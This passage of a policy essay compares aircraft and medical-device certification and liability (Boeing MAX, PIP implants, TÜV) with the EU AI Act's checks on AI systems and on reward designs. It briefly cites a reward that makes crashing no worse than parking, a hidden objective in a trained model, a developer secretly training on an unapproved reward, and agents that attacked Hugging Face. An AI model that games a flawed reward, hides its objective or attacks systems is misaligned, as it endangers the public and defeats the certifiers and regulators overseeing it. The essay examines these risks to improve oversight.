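Individuals have borne little of the legal responsibility. Forkner is the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged over the MAX, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Later that year Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors after the crashes.

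The FAA is hard to sue. American law lets people claim damages for federal employees' negligence, except in decisions that involve discretion and policy. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that exception to aircraft certification. Families of people killed in a cabin fire argued that the FAA's predecessor had certified the aircraft without properly inspecting it. The court held that the agency could rely on manufacturers and make only spot checks, and that judges should not second-guess how it used its limited staff.

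In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the court ruled that the exception does not cover officials who ignore a step that the rules require. This limit would probably not help the MAX families much. JATR mainly criticised how much the FAA delegated and how few engineers it assigned, which resemble the choices that the court protected in 1984. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found no breach of the rules, though it did find gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS.

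A reasonable argument for this immunity is that a regulator exposed to damages after every crash might refuse to certify anything unfamiliar, and taxpayers would pay for manufacturers' mistakes. But it also means that the regulator, which had the final say over the design, owed the victims nothing for a poor decision. A private certifier cannot rely on this immunity, so its liability is a separate question.

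### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses several of these failures. The FAA must now check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings of compliance or the review of safety assessments for critical features of an airliner's design. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, explain how it can fail, and report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must also individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

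Under these rules, Boeing would have had to disclose the increase to 2.5 degrees and the simulator result. The FAA would also have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the safety assessment to Boeing. The law still depends on the manufacturer reporting honestly and on the FAA having enough specialists to understand the reports.

Boeing kept its delegated unit throughout, but it lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each newly built aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA took over this task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and that September it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. This restored some of Boeing's power to verify individual aircraft but gave it no new authority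 to decide whether a design is right.

### The defence of delegation

Aviation became extremely safe while regulators delegated heavily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. American airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. JATR concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved, and it did not recommend ending delegation.

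Flying has been very safe under delegation, but this record does not show that delegation made it safe. Engines, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. The American figure also leaves out the MAX crashes, because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines.

A better argument for delegation is that Boeing's delegates had knowledge that the FAA lacked. In December 2015, one of them asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An ideal outside reviewer would have asked the same question. Boeing's experts considered the danger and decided that pilots could handle it. The delegate's expertise was useful, but nobody outside Boeing evaluated the answer.

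Having the FAA take back all the delegated work would not guarantee independence either. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour on two other safety issues, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of the FAA's certification staff said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

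### When an approved design changes

The history of MCAS suggests that approval of a reward design should apply only to the version reviewed. Changing one number can invalidate the approval. In the Qwen-AgentWorld example, a different weighting reversed which prediction training favoured. A certificate for a reward design, like one for a grader, should therefore lapse when the code, weights or graders change, unless the certifier agrees that the change is harmless.

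Reviews of a modified design should also cover any unchanged parts that affect the changes, as JATR recommends. The rules for modified aircraft required reviewers to examine only each change and the parts it affected. The angle-of-attack sensor affected MCAS, but it fell outside the review because it was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it. For a language model, the broader review would include an unchanged test suite that a developer has used only to report scores and now wants to use as a reward.

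A full review of every small adjustment would be impractical, and JATR accepts that the depth of a review should depend on the effect of the change. The designer should not be the only judge of that effect, since Boeing had classed the low-speed extension as needing no new assessment. A certifier could receive an automatic record of every change to the reward and choose which to examine. After the crashes, the FAA got an outside evaluation of the redesigned MCAS from a separate team of safety, systems and flight-test experts, described in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

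### Inheriting the designer's assumptions

A certifier that relies on the designer's assumptions inherits any mistakes in them. If two reviewers each miss one arithmetic error in ten and work independently, both will miss only one error in a hundred. But if both accept that pilots respond in four seconds, the second review won't reveal that this assumption is wrong. The FAA's case was worse because its own guidance had supplied the four-second figure, so the same figure in Boeing's analysis was not independent evidence.

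Reward designs contain similar assumptions about people. For example, an AI agent might manage a company's files under a human supervisor who can block harmful deletions. Each harmful deletion that gets through does damage worth 1,000 points. The developer assumes that the supervisor misses one in a hundred, so it sets the penalty for attempting one at $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$ points. If a busy supervisor who approves hundreds of actions a day misses three in ten, the penalty should be 300 points. An auditor who checked only the multiplication would approve a penalty thirty times too small.

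To test the assumption, the auditor would have to measure how often supervisors miss harmful deletions during ordinary work, when they are tired, are handling other alerts and do not know they are being tested. The designers of ACAS X had allowed for slow pilots in their model. Boeing's simulator tests for the MAX never combined an unwanted activation with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

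## PIP breast implants: whether a certifier must compensate those harmed

Private certifiers do not have the FAA's protection against claims for damages. French courts have spent more than a decade deciding what the German certifier TÜV Rheinland owes women whose breast implants contained industrial silicone.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made the implants. PIP sold nearly a million defective ones between 2001 and 2010, and there may be about 400,000 victims, mainly in Latin America, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. Its gel cost a seventh as much as medical-grade silicone, according to Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017). TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules.

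### Files, procedures and announced visits

Under the EU directive then in force, PIP needed a CE mark to sell implants and a notified body's approval to use the mark. A manufacturer chose and paid its own notified body. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, records that in 1997 TÜV certified PIP's quality system, which covered the procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV later renewed that approval three times. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and certified the design. The file specified a gel from the supplier Nusil.

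PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, so many of the women never received the approved design. That design therefore did not cause their injuries.

TÜV had to check periodically that PIP was following its approved procedures, which it did by reviewing documents, questioning staff and following selected batches through the factory. It announced its visits, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard an audit was coming. TÜV did not test the implants themselves. In DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*, TÜV maintains that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process. A patient who saw the CE mark could easily have assumed that somebody independent had checked the implants' contents.

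The fraud ended when inspectors from the French medical products regulator visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its insurer, Allianz, had to compensate the women, but the policy capped the total at €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mise en place d'un dispositif d'indemnisation pour les femmes victimes des prothèses*. That is €100 for each of the 30,000 women in France who had the implants. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence and a €75,000 fine, and died in 2019.

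That left victims to seek compensation from TÜV. Its lawyer has complained that PIP, which committed the deception, is missing from the litigation, while TÜV, which validated PIP's procedures, has to defend itself. The complaint is understandable, since PIP's founder was also convicted of defrauding TÜV, but a certifier's liability matters most when the manufacturer cannot pay.

### When a certifier must look further

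The patients had no contract with TÜV, so they had to sue in tort, the law covering harm between people who have no agreement with each other. In England and the United States, a claimant who alleges carelessness must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. French law has no separate test for a duty of care, so a claimant there must show fault, harm and a causal link between them.

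Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Lower German courts rejected her claim, and on appeal the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body. The EU court ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* in February 2017. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court recognised that protecting patients is one purpose of the notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages directly.

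The court held that a notified body had no general obligation to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply with the directive, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

In June 2017 the German Federal Court dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no warning signs that should have made TÜV look further. Three years later the same court considered a health insurer's claim for the cost of follow-up operations. German courts had at first denied that notified bodies owe patients a duty, but the court held that the rules for these bodies do protect patients, so a careless one can owe them damages. It sent the case back for a decision on whether TÜV had been careless.

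### The missing gel

In France, PIP's purchasing records provided the evidence of a warning sign. Criminal investigators found that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed six tonnes. The company had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but had not added false purchases of Nusil gel in their place.

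TÜV argued that this looks obvious only in hindsight. PIP bought many materials for many products, so an auditor would have had to pick out one gel, match it to one type of implant, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV saw no reason to do this unless it suspected fraud. It also pointed out that the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants between 2002 and 2007 was around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers.

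The argument has some force for years in which PIP merely bought too little gel, but it is weak for 2004, when PIP bought none. TÜV's auditors told the investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had checked the purchasing department. The French judges concluded that a year without any purchases of the main ingredient was the kind of sign that *Schmitt* requires a notified body to pursue. Either a surprise visit or asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have exposed the fraud.

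On this reasoning, TÜV was at fault for missing something in records that its auditors had examined, although *Schmitt* did not oblige it to examine business records in general. Awkwardly, a certifier that never opened the purchasing records might have been in a stronger legal position.

### Thirteen years of French judgments

The commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay about 1,700 women €3,000 each while experts assessed their injuries. TÜV paid €5.8 million. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 because the appeal judges had not considered whether PIP's accounts would have shown that its gel purchases bore no relation to its sales.

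A second group of more than 20,000 women won €60 million in Toulon in 2017, or €3,000 each. In 2021 the Aix court upheld about €40 million of this for just over 13,000 women and rejected just over 6,200 claims for lack of evidence, according to DW's *PIP breast implants*. La Nación's *Tribunal francés condena a indemizar a otras 7.000 demandantes por prótesis PIP* reports a further award of €2,500 each to 7,000 more women in January 2023. Most of these sums are advances or small flat payments, but 13 women received an average of €16,555 in 2023 after individual assessments, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

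On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation settled that TÜV and its French subsidiary, which had carried out the audits as a subcontractor, were at fault, but it left open how far back their liability went. The Aix judges had made them liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began late in 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing gel in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory. Missing a warning in 2004 could not have led to the CE marking of an implant sold in 2001. In a parallel case it also overturned a Paris ruling that had counted liability only from September 2006 and so excluded several hundred women. It sent these cases to the appeal court in Lyon.

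The Cour de cassation has since kept the same approach. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite rulings from January and June 2024 in which the courts again treated the lack of unannounced inspections, or of inspections prompted by evidence, as grounds for liability.

The victims' lawyer, Olivier Aumaître, once estimated the possible bill at €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, or €6 billion. TÜV Rheinland's *Today for Tomorrow* gives the company's 2025 operating profit as €242.3 million, so paying that bill would take almost 25 years of profits at that level. The awards to date total far less because most victims have not brought a successful claim.

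Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'Afssaps mise en cause dans l'affaire des prothèses PIP* reports that a court also found the French state's medical products regulator at fault for failing to investigate between April and December 2009.

### Surprise visits become compulsory

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took effect for most purposes in May 2021, made them compulsory. For devices like breast implants, the notified body must now visit without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. During its regular surveillance, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices.

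The last of these would have exposed PIP. It also removes most of the argument about warning signs, since a notified body that skips a compulsory check is at fault whether or not it had grounds for suspicion. But if a fraud begins at the start of a five-year period and the only surprise visit comes at a random date within it, the fraud will run for two and a half years on average before the visit.

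A certifier of reward designs could make the same comparison of quantities. Suppose a developer submits one reward function for approval and trains its product on another. The training logs might record 2,000 hours of computing with the approved function, while the developer was billed for 20,000. There may be an innocent explanation, such as abandoned experiments, but the certifier would know to ask about the other 18,000 hours.

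### A ship and a fire extinguisher

Courts in England and the United States have reached opposite results on whether a certifier owes anything to people who did not hire it. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), a cargo ship developed a crack in its hull. A surveyor from its classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, first called for permanent repairs but then let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank about a week later. The cargo owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was capped by law, and sued the society for the remaining $5.7 million.

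The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim by four to one. The majority assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but thought that a duty of care would not be "fair, just and reasonable". International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both carried insurance. Making the society pay would add another layer of insurance, and shipowners would ultimately bear the cost. The judges also worried that societies would try to avoid liability by refusing to survey the ships that most needed it.

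That decision gives certifiers only limited protection. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. The judges distinguished the shipping case, which concerned commercial property and a settled scheme for sharing losses. A PIP patient's claim would resemble the passenger's much more than the cargo owners'.

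American courts have a more general rule. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, applies to anyone who takes on a service for another party that the provider should recognise as necessary to protect third persons. A careless provider can be liable for physical harm to a third person or that person's property if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that its client owed the victim, or if the harm resulted from someone relying on the service.

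In *Hempstead v General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware applied this rule to Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing organisation. A man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher argued that the organisation had been careless in testing and approving the design. The court refused to throw out his claim, accepting that a tester could owe a duty to people who used the product. It did not find that the testing had been careless.

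Two years later, in *Hanberry v Hearst*, a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of a magazine that had given them its seal of approval. The judges limited the claim to carelessness about the shoes' general design and materials, so the publisher would not have had to pay if the fault had been in her pair alone.

### The four rules applied to a bad reward

Suppose a company trains delivery vans on the reward from the earlier 10 km example. The reward gives 10 points per kilometre and deducts 200 for a crash, so a van that crashes once every 20 km scores no worse than one that stays parked. A certifier signs a statement that this reward is appropriate for public roads. One of the vans then injures a pedestrian and destroys a retailer's goods, and the company goes bankrupt.

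A French court would ask whether the certifier was at fault and whether that fault caused the losses, and it could award compensation to both victims. The pedestrian's lawyer would compare the penalty to the missing gel, since dividing 200 by 10 is enough to reveal the problem. To rely on the German ruling of 2020, the victims would also need a certification law meant to protect people like them, which a purely voluntary certificate would not provide.

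In England, the pedestrian could rely on the aircraft case. The retailer would have more trouble, especially if its contract with the van company already limited what it could recover. In the United States, Section 324A covers damaged goods as well as injuries, so both could sue if they met one of its conditions, for example by showing that the van company had cancelled its own safety review because it had the certificate.

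*Hempstead* is a closer precedent for this case than PIP. TÜV failed at verification, because it did not notice that a manufacturer had departed from an approved design, whereas the certifier of the vans approved a design that was itself wrong. French judges could hold TÜV to a specification that everybody accepted, but a court judging the vans' certifier would first have to decide what a competent certifier should have thought of the reward.

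That is easy for the crash penalty but harder for other choices, such as how much a passenger's comfort should count against a cyclist's. Tort law generally makes professionals pay for carelessness, not for every mistake, so a certifier that consulted the right people and applied the known checks would probably owe nothing, even if most of the public later disliked the result. This is fair to the certifier, but a victim of a reasonable misjudgement about values would have no claim against it, and might have none against a bankrupt developer.

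Some victims would struggle to get compensation under any of these rules. If a certifier approves watch time as the reward for a video app, users may lose hours they would rather have spent on something else. Section 324A would not cover them, because they have suffered no physical harm, and a French court would want proof of a definite loss.

The victims would also have to prove that a better reward would have prevented the accident. This is easier with software, because an expert could retrain the van's model with a larger penalty, replay the accident many times in simulation, and count how often each version hits the pedestrian. This works only if someone has kept the model, the training data and the code. METR could not rerun the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind them.

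### Careful certifiers and absent ones

The economic argument for liability is that a certifier will take more care if it pays for its mistakes. Let $L$ be the damages it would owe after missing a fraud, $p_0$ the chance of missing one without an extra check, and $p_1$ the chance with it. If the check costs $c$, it is worth making when

$$c < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

Suppose a certifier that misses a large fraud owes €60 million, the amount of the 2017 award, and that surprise visits cost €10,000 per client and cut the chance of missing such a fraud from 0.1% to 0.04%. The visits reduce expected damages per client from €60,000 to €24,000. That saves the certifier €36,000, more than the visits cost, so it will make them. If it owed nothing, the visits would only cost it money and annoy the client. Reputation also provides some incentive, but TÜV had a good reputation to protect and still made no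 surprise visits.

The case for liability is stronger when the company being certified pays the certifier. Prescrire, a French medical journal, notes that the Cour de cassation described close ties between PIP and TÜV's French subsidiary, where auditing had become mixed up with managing the financial relationship. If a certifier owes damages to harmed patients, it has a reason to report findings that the company paying it won't like.

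Certifiers might also withdraw. With the same numbers, a certifier that makes €20,000 from the client before paying for surprise visits and damages expects to lose €14,000 after paying for both. It can raise its fee by that much, which is reasonable if the product is worth it. But nobody can estimate such probabilities for a new kind of AI system, and a cautious certifier might turn it away at any price a small developer could afford. Certifiers would then compete to approve low-risk systems, such as film recommenders, and turn away the most dangerous ones, which is what the House of Lords feared would happen with ships.

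There is little direct evidence on how often liability makes certifiers leave the business. TÜV Rheinland has stayed. In 2025, twelve years after the first judgment against it, the company earned more than in 2024, although it might have reacted differently if it had had to pay billions.

Insurance keeps certifiers in business and ensures there is money for victims, but it can also weaken certifiers' incentive to be careful. If careful and careless certifiers pay the same premium, surprise visits again bring no financial benefit. An insurer can correct for this by inspecting certifiers' methods and charging the careless ones more. To do that, it needs a record of past losses, and hardly any exists for approved reward designs.

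A certifier can also protect itself by promising less. It could certify only that the training code correctly implements the reward in the developer's file, rather than that the reward is appropriate for public roads. The narrower statement would be true of the delivery vans, and neither victim could easily show that the certifier had done its job badly. TÜV relied on a similar distinction when it said it had to inspect PIP's process and not the implants. A narrow certificate is honest if readers understand it, but developers have a strong incentive to advertise it as a broader one.

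Lawmakers can prevent this by prescribing what a certifier must check, as the EU did for implants, and they may have to do the same for the notified bodies that assess AI. The EU knew what to prescribe because investigators had worked out how PIP deceived its auditors. A law could already require a certifier to calculate how many crashes a driving reward permits, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for deciding whether a video app should reward watch time.

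## The EU AI Act: what a notified body checks and who stays liable

Notified bodies, the private inspectors that approve medical implants in the European Union, will also assess some AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, anyone who wants to sell a "high-risk" system must first show that it meets a list of requirements. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, makes this assessment alone for most systems, but for some a notified body has to agree.

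The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the stand-alone uses, so the December 2027 date applies to hiring tools.

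### Who assesses which system

The Act names eight areas in which a stand-alone system can be high-risk, including education, employment and policing. In seven of them, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks: the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a declaration, because no third party has attested to the system's conformity.

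The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider can assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied official EU standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

AI in a medical device, a lift or another product with its own EU safety law goes through that law's procedure, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. Some of these laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow official standards, an option that remains open if they also follow standards covering the AI requirements.

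Several systems from earlier sections fall outside this scheme. Cars and aircraft have separate approval regimes, which are supposed to adopt similar requirements eventually. The July amendments moved machinery into the same group. A video app that rewards watch time would not normally count as high-risk, although another EU law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks and undergo audits.

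The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to take on the work.

### What a notified body can see

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the full procedure. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also visit the premises where the provider develops the system.

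The notified body can inspect the trained model and its parameters only if that is necessary, all other reasonable means have failed, and it gives reasons for the request. Leaving the model until last suits systems whose faults come from their data. It is less suited to finding a hidden objective, since several of the best techniques for that need the weights from the start. The annex does not mention reward functions or graders, but a notified body could still ask for their code as further evidence. It would need the code to confirm that the provider trained the model on the documented objective.

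The provider must report any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. This is stricter than the procedure for MCAS, where Boeing decided that the low-speed version needed no new safety assessment. But the provider still decides which changes to report. A system that keeps learning after its sale can also change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance.

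### The duty to state what is optimised

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to record "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the system's "different parameters". The documentation must also give the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate. The duty covers every high-risk system, including those that providers assess themselves.

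This is close to the core of a Reward Report, but the law requires it. It differs in two important ways. The provider does not have to publish the documentation, so only authorities and notified bodies are likely to read it. The provider also does not have to list the objectives it considered and rejected, except for trade-offs it made to comply with the Act.

The clause could also allow a very short answer, because the annex does not define "parameters". If the word includes the weights in a reward, the developers of a self-driving system would have to disclose how many points the reward deducts for a crash, and an assessor could repeat Knox and colleagues' arithmetic. If it means only the inputs the model uses, the developers could write that the system optimises for "safe and efficient driving" and leave out the numbers that determine how safe the driving is.

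Smaller companies may disclose even less. The Act lets small and medium-sized firms supply the same elements on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The July amendments extended this option to slightly larger firms. Many makers of hiring software are small, so how much detail they give about their software's objectives will depend on how the Commission words the form.

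### Grounds for rejecting an objective

A notified body must refuse a certificate if the system does not meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It can therefore reject an objective that the provider has not documented or that creates unacceptable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. But these requirements do not include having the right objective. The annex requires the provider to retrain the system if the training data are at fault, and has no equivalent rule for a bad objective.

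The best argument for a wider power is that providers must test against metrics that suit the system's intended purpose, so an assessor could object that the objective does not serve it. But the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, so the assessor has no other purpose to compare the system with. Suppose a provider declares that its software finds the best-qualified applicants but trains it to predict how long they will stay. The assessor could reasonably reject the metric, but the provider could then remove the mismatch by changing the declared purpose to finding applicants who are likely to stay, without changing the software.

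The legislature has already judged a few purposes unacceptable, so an assessor can apply those bans without a theory of what makes an objective good. For example, the Act bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions and some kinds of social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Medical-device law gives notified bodies more grounds to question a product's objective than the AI Act does. A manufacturer must show that a device's benefits to patients outweigh its risks, using outcomes that matter to patients. If software for reading scans saved radiologists time but did nothing for patients, a notified body could question the software's objective, because the law requires the device to benefit patients.

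### Ranking applicants by how long they will stay

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants. It trains a model on past personnel records to predict how many months each applicant would stay, and the software lists those with the longest predicted stays first. Employers like this because replacing staff is expensive.

Suppose that in the records women stayed for 30 months on average and men for 36, perhaps because employers had refused requests for part-time work after parental leave. If the predictions for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, and the employer interviews everyone above 42 months, the shares who get an interview are

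$$P\left(Z > \tfrac{42-36}{12}\right) \approx 31\% \text{ of men}, \qquad P\left(Z > \tfrac{42-30}{12}\right) \approx 16\% \text{ of women}$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The predictions may be perfectly accurate. The gap arises because the software ranks people by something that past employers' behaviour had affected.

Two other objections apply regardless of sex. One applicant might stay four years and do work worth 100 units a year, for a total of 400, while another stays six years and does work worth 60 a year, for a total of 360. The software ranks the second higher, even though the first is worth more to the employer. It also favours people who have few other job options, since they are less likely to leave.

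| Stage | Who judges | How they could challenge the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider's staff | Drop the target if they cannot reduce the risk of discrimination to a level they consider acceptable |
| Documentation | The provider's staff | Find that they cannot justify the target or the metric in writing |
| Conformity assessment | The provider's staff | Refuse to sign the declaration |
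| Purchase | The employer | Choose other software, or ask for a different target |
| Use | Workers' representatives | Object when the employer informs them; in Germany, a works council must agree to selection guidelines |
| After sale | The market surveillance authority | Demand the documentation and order changes |
| Lawsuit | An applicant and a court | Make the employer justify a practice that disadvantages women |

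Nobody outside the company has to review the objective before the first sale. The provider must consider discrimination, because it is a risk to a fundamental right, and must examine its data for bias. The provider might respond by removing information about career breaks or adjusting the predictions, and still rank people by how long they are likely to stay. The Act does not require it to consider whether an employer would be better off with the applicant worth 400 units, or whether it is fair to favour people who can't easily leave.

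A notified body would improve only part of this. If the Commission extended the notified-body procedure to hiring, an independent assessor could run its own tests, find the gap between 31% and 16%, and refuse a certificate until the provider had dealt with it. The other two objections would give the assessor no clear ground for refusal.

The market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale, has a broader power. Under Article 82 of the Act, it can order changes to a system that meets every requirement but endangers fundamental rights or another public interest. A body that enforces equality law can also ask this authority for the provider's documentation. These powers could apply to the choice of objective, but someone first has to notice the problem. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, although the Act gives applicants a right to an explanation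 of the software's role in the decision.

Courts already examine objectives in discrimination cases. If an apparently neutral practice disadvantages women, EU law requires the employer to show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Keeping staff is probably a legitimate aim. The employer would have more trouble showing that it was necessary to rank people by how many months they were predicted to stay if offering part-time work would have kept staff just as well. This court review comes closer to validation than anything in the Act's conformity assessment, but it happens after the harm and covers only legally protected characteristics.

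### Standards and assessors still to come

Official standards could fill in some of what the Act leaves open. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write them, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirement it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management systems, had official status. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it entered into force on 14 October.

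That standard, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to every sector, so it is unlikely to contain a rule about what hiring software should maximise. The standards on risk management and bias, which are still in development, could help an assessor more, for example by requiring a provider to compare its chosen target with alternatives.

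Standards committees would then be making choices about values. When the European Ombudsman asked how open and inclusive this process is, the European Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard before giving it official status. This review gives a public body the final decision, but applicants and workers would have more influence if they helped draft the standards.

There may not yet be any notified bodies designated under the Act. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation to start only after further EU and national rules were in place, perhaps in early 2027. Most member states are also late in naming the two authorities the Act requires, one of which designates notified bodies. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute.

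Notified bodies that already work under product-safety laws can start assessing AI in the products those laws cover without a separate designation, if they have shown that they are independent and competent enough. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned of a shortage of assessors. The postponement gives notified bodies more time to hire people who understand machine learning, but it also extends the period in which nobody has to check the systems.

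### What the provider and the notified body owe

By signing the declaration of conformity, the provider takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements, whether or not a notified body was involved. It must keep the documentation for ten years, correct faults and report serious incidents. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

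A notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and it may not help design the systems it assesses or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It remains fully responsible for work it subcontracts. It also needs "appropriate" liability insurance unless the state assumes its liability, but the Act sets no minimum sum. Authorities can fine it on the same scale as providers. However, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did for its implants. The provider must declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere. This stops it from trying several assessors at once, but it can still pick the one with the most lenient reputation.

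The main new law on compensating victims is the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a system can be defective even if it does what its designers specified.

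In the delivery-van example, the injured pedestrian could sue the maker of the driving software. If the claim was plausible, a court could order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the reward function and the reasons for its weights. If the maker refused, the court would presume the product was defective. A certificate would not in itself be a defence. The retailer could not use the directive, because it covers only individuals and excludes property used solely for business.

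The rejected job applicant could not use the directive either, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination or lost salary alone is not enough. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive that would have made other claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant's remaining option is a claim under discrimination law, usually against the employer.

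The directive also does not make notified bodies liable for defects in the products they assess. A victim seeking compensation from one must rely on national law, as the women with PIP implants did. For harm caused by a documented but badly chosen objective, the victim would have to show that the notified body had a duty to question it. The notified body could argue, with good support from the Act's list of requirements, that judging the objective was not its job.

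### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and developers do not need a notified body's approval to release one. Annex XI requires them to document what the model is designed to optimise for, with the reasons for their main design choices, and to give this to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. A language model's objective is much harder to describe than a hiring tool's. A developer could truthfully state that it first trained the model to predict text and then to satisfy human raters and automatic graders, without disclosing what those graders reward.

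The AI Office can investigate further. The Commission has been able to demand access to leading models since 2 August 2026, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Commission can also call on outside experts. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the EU appointed 60 of them in June.

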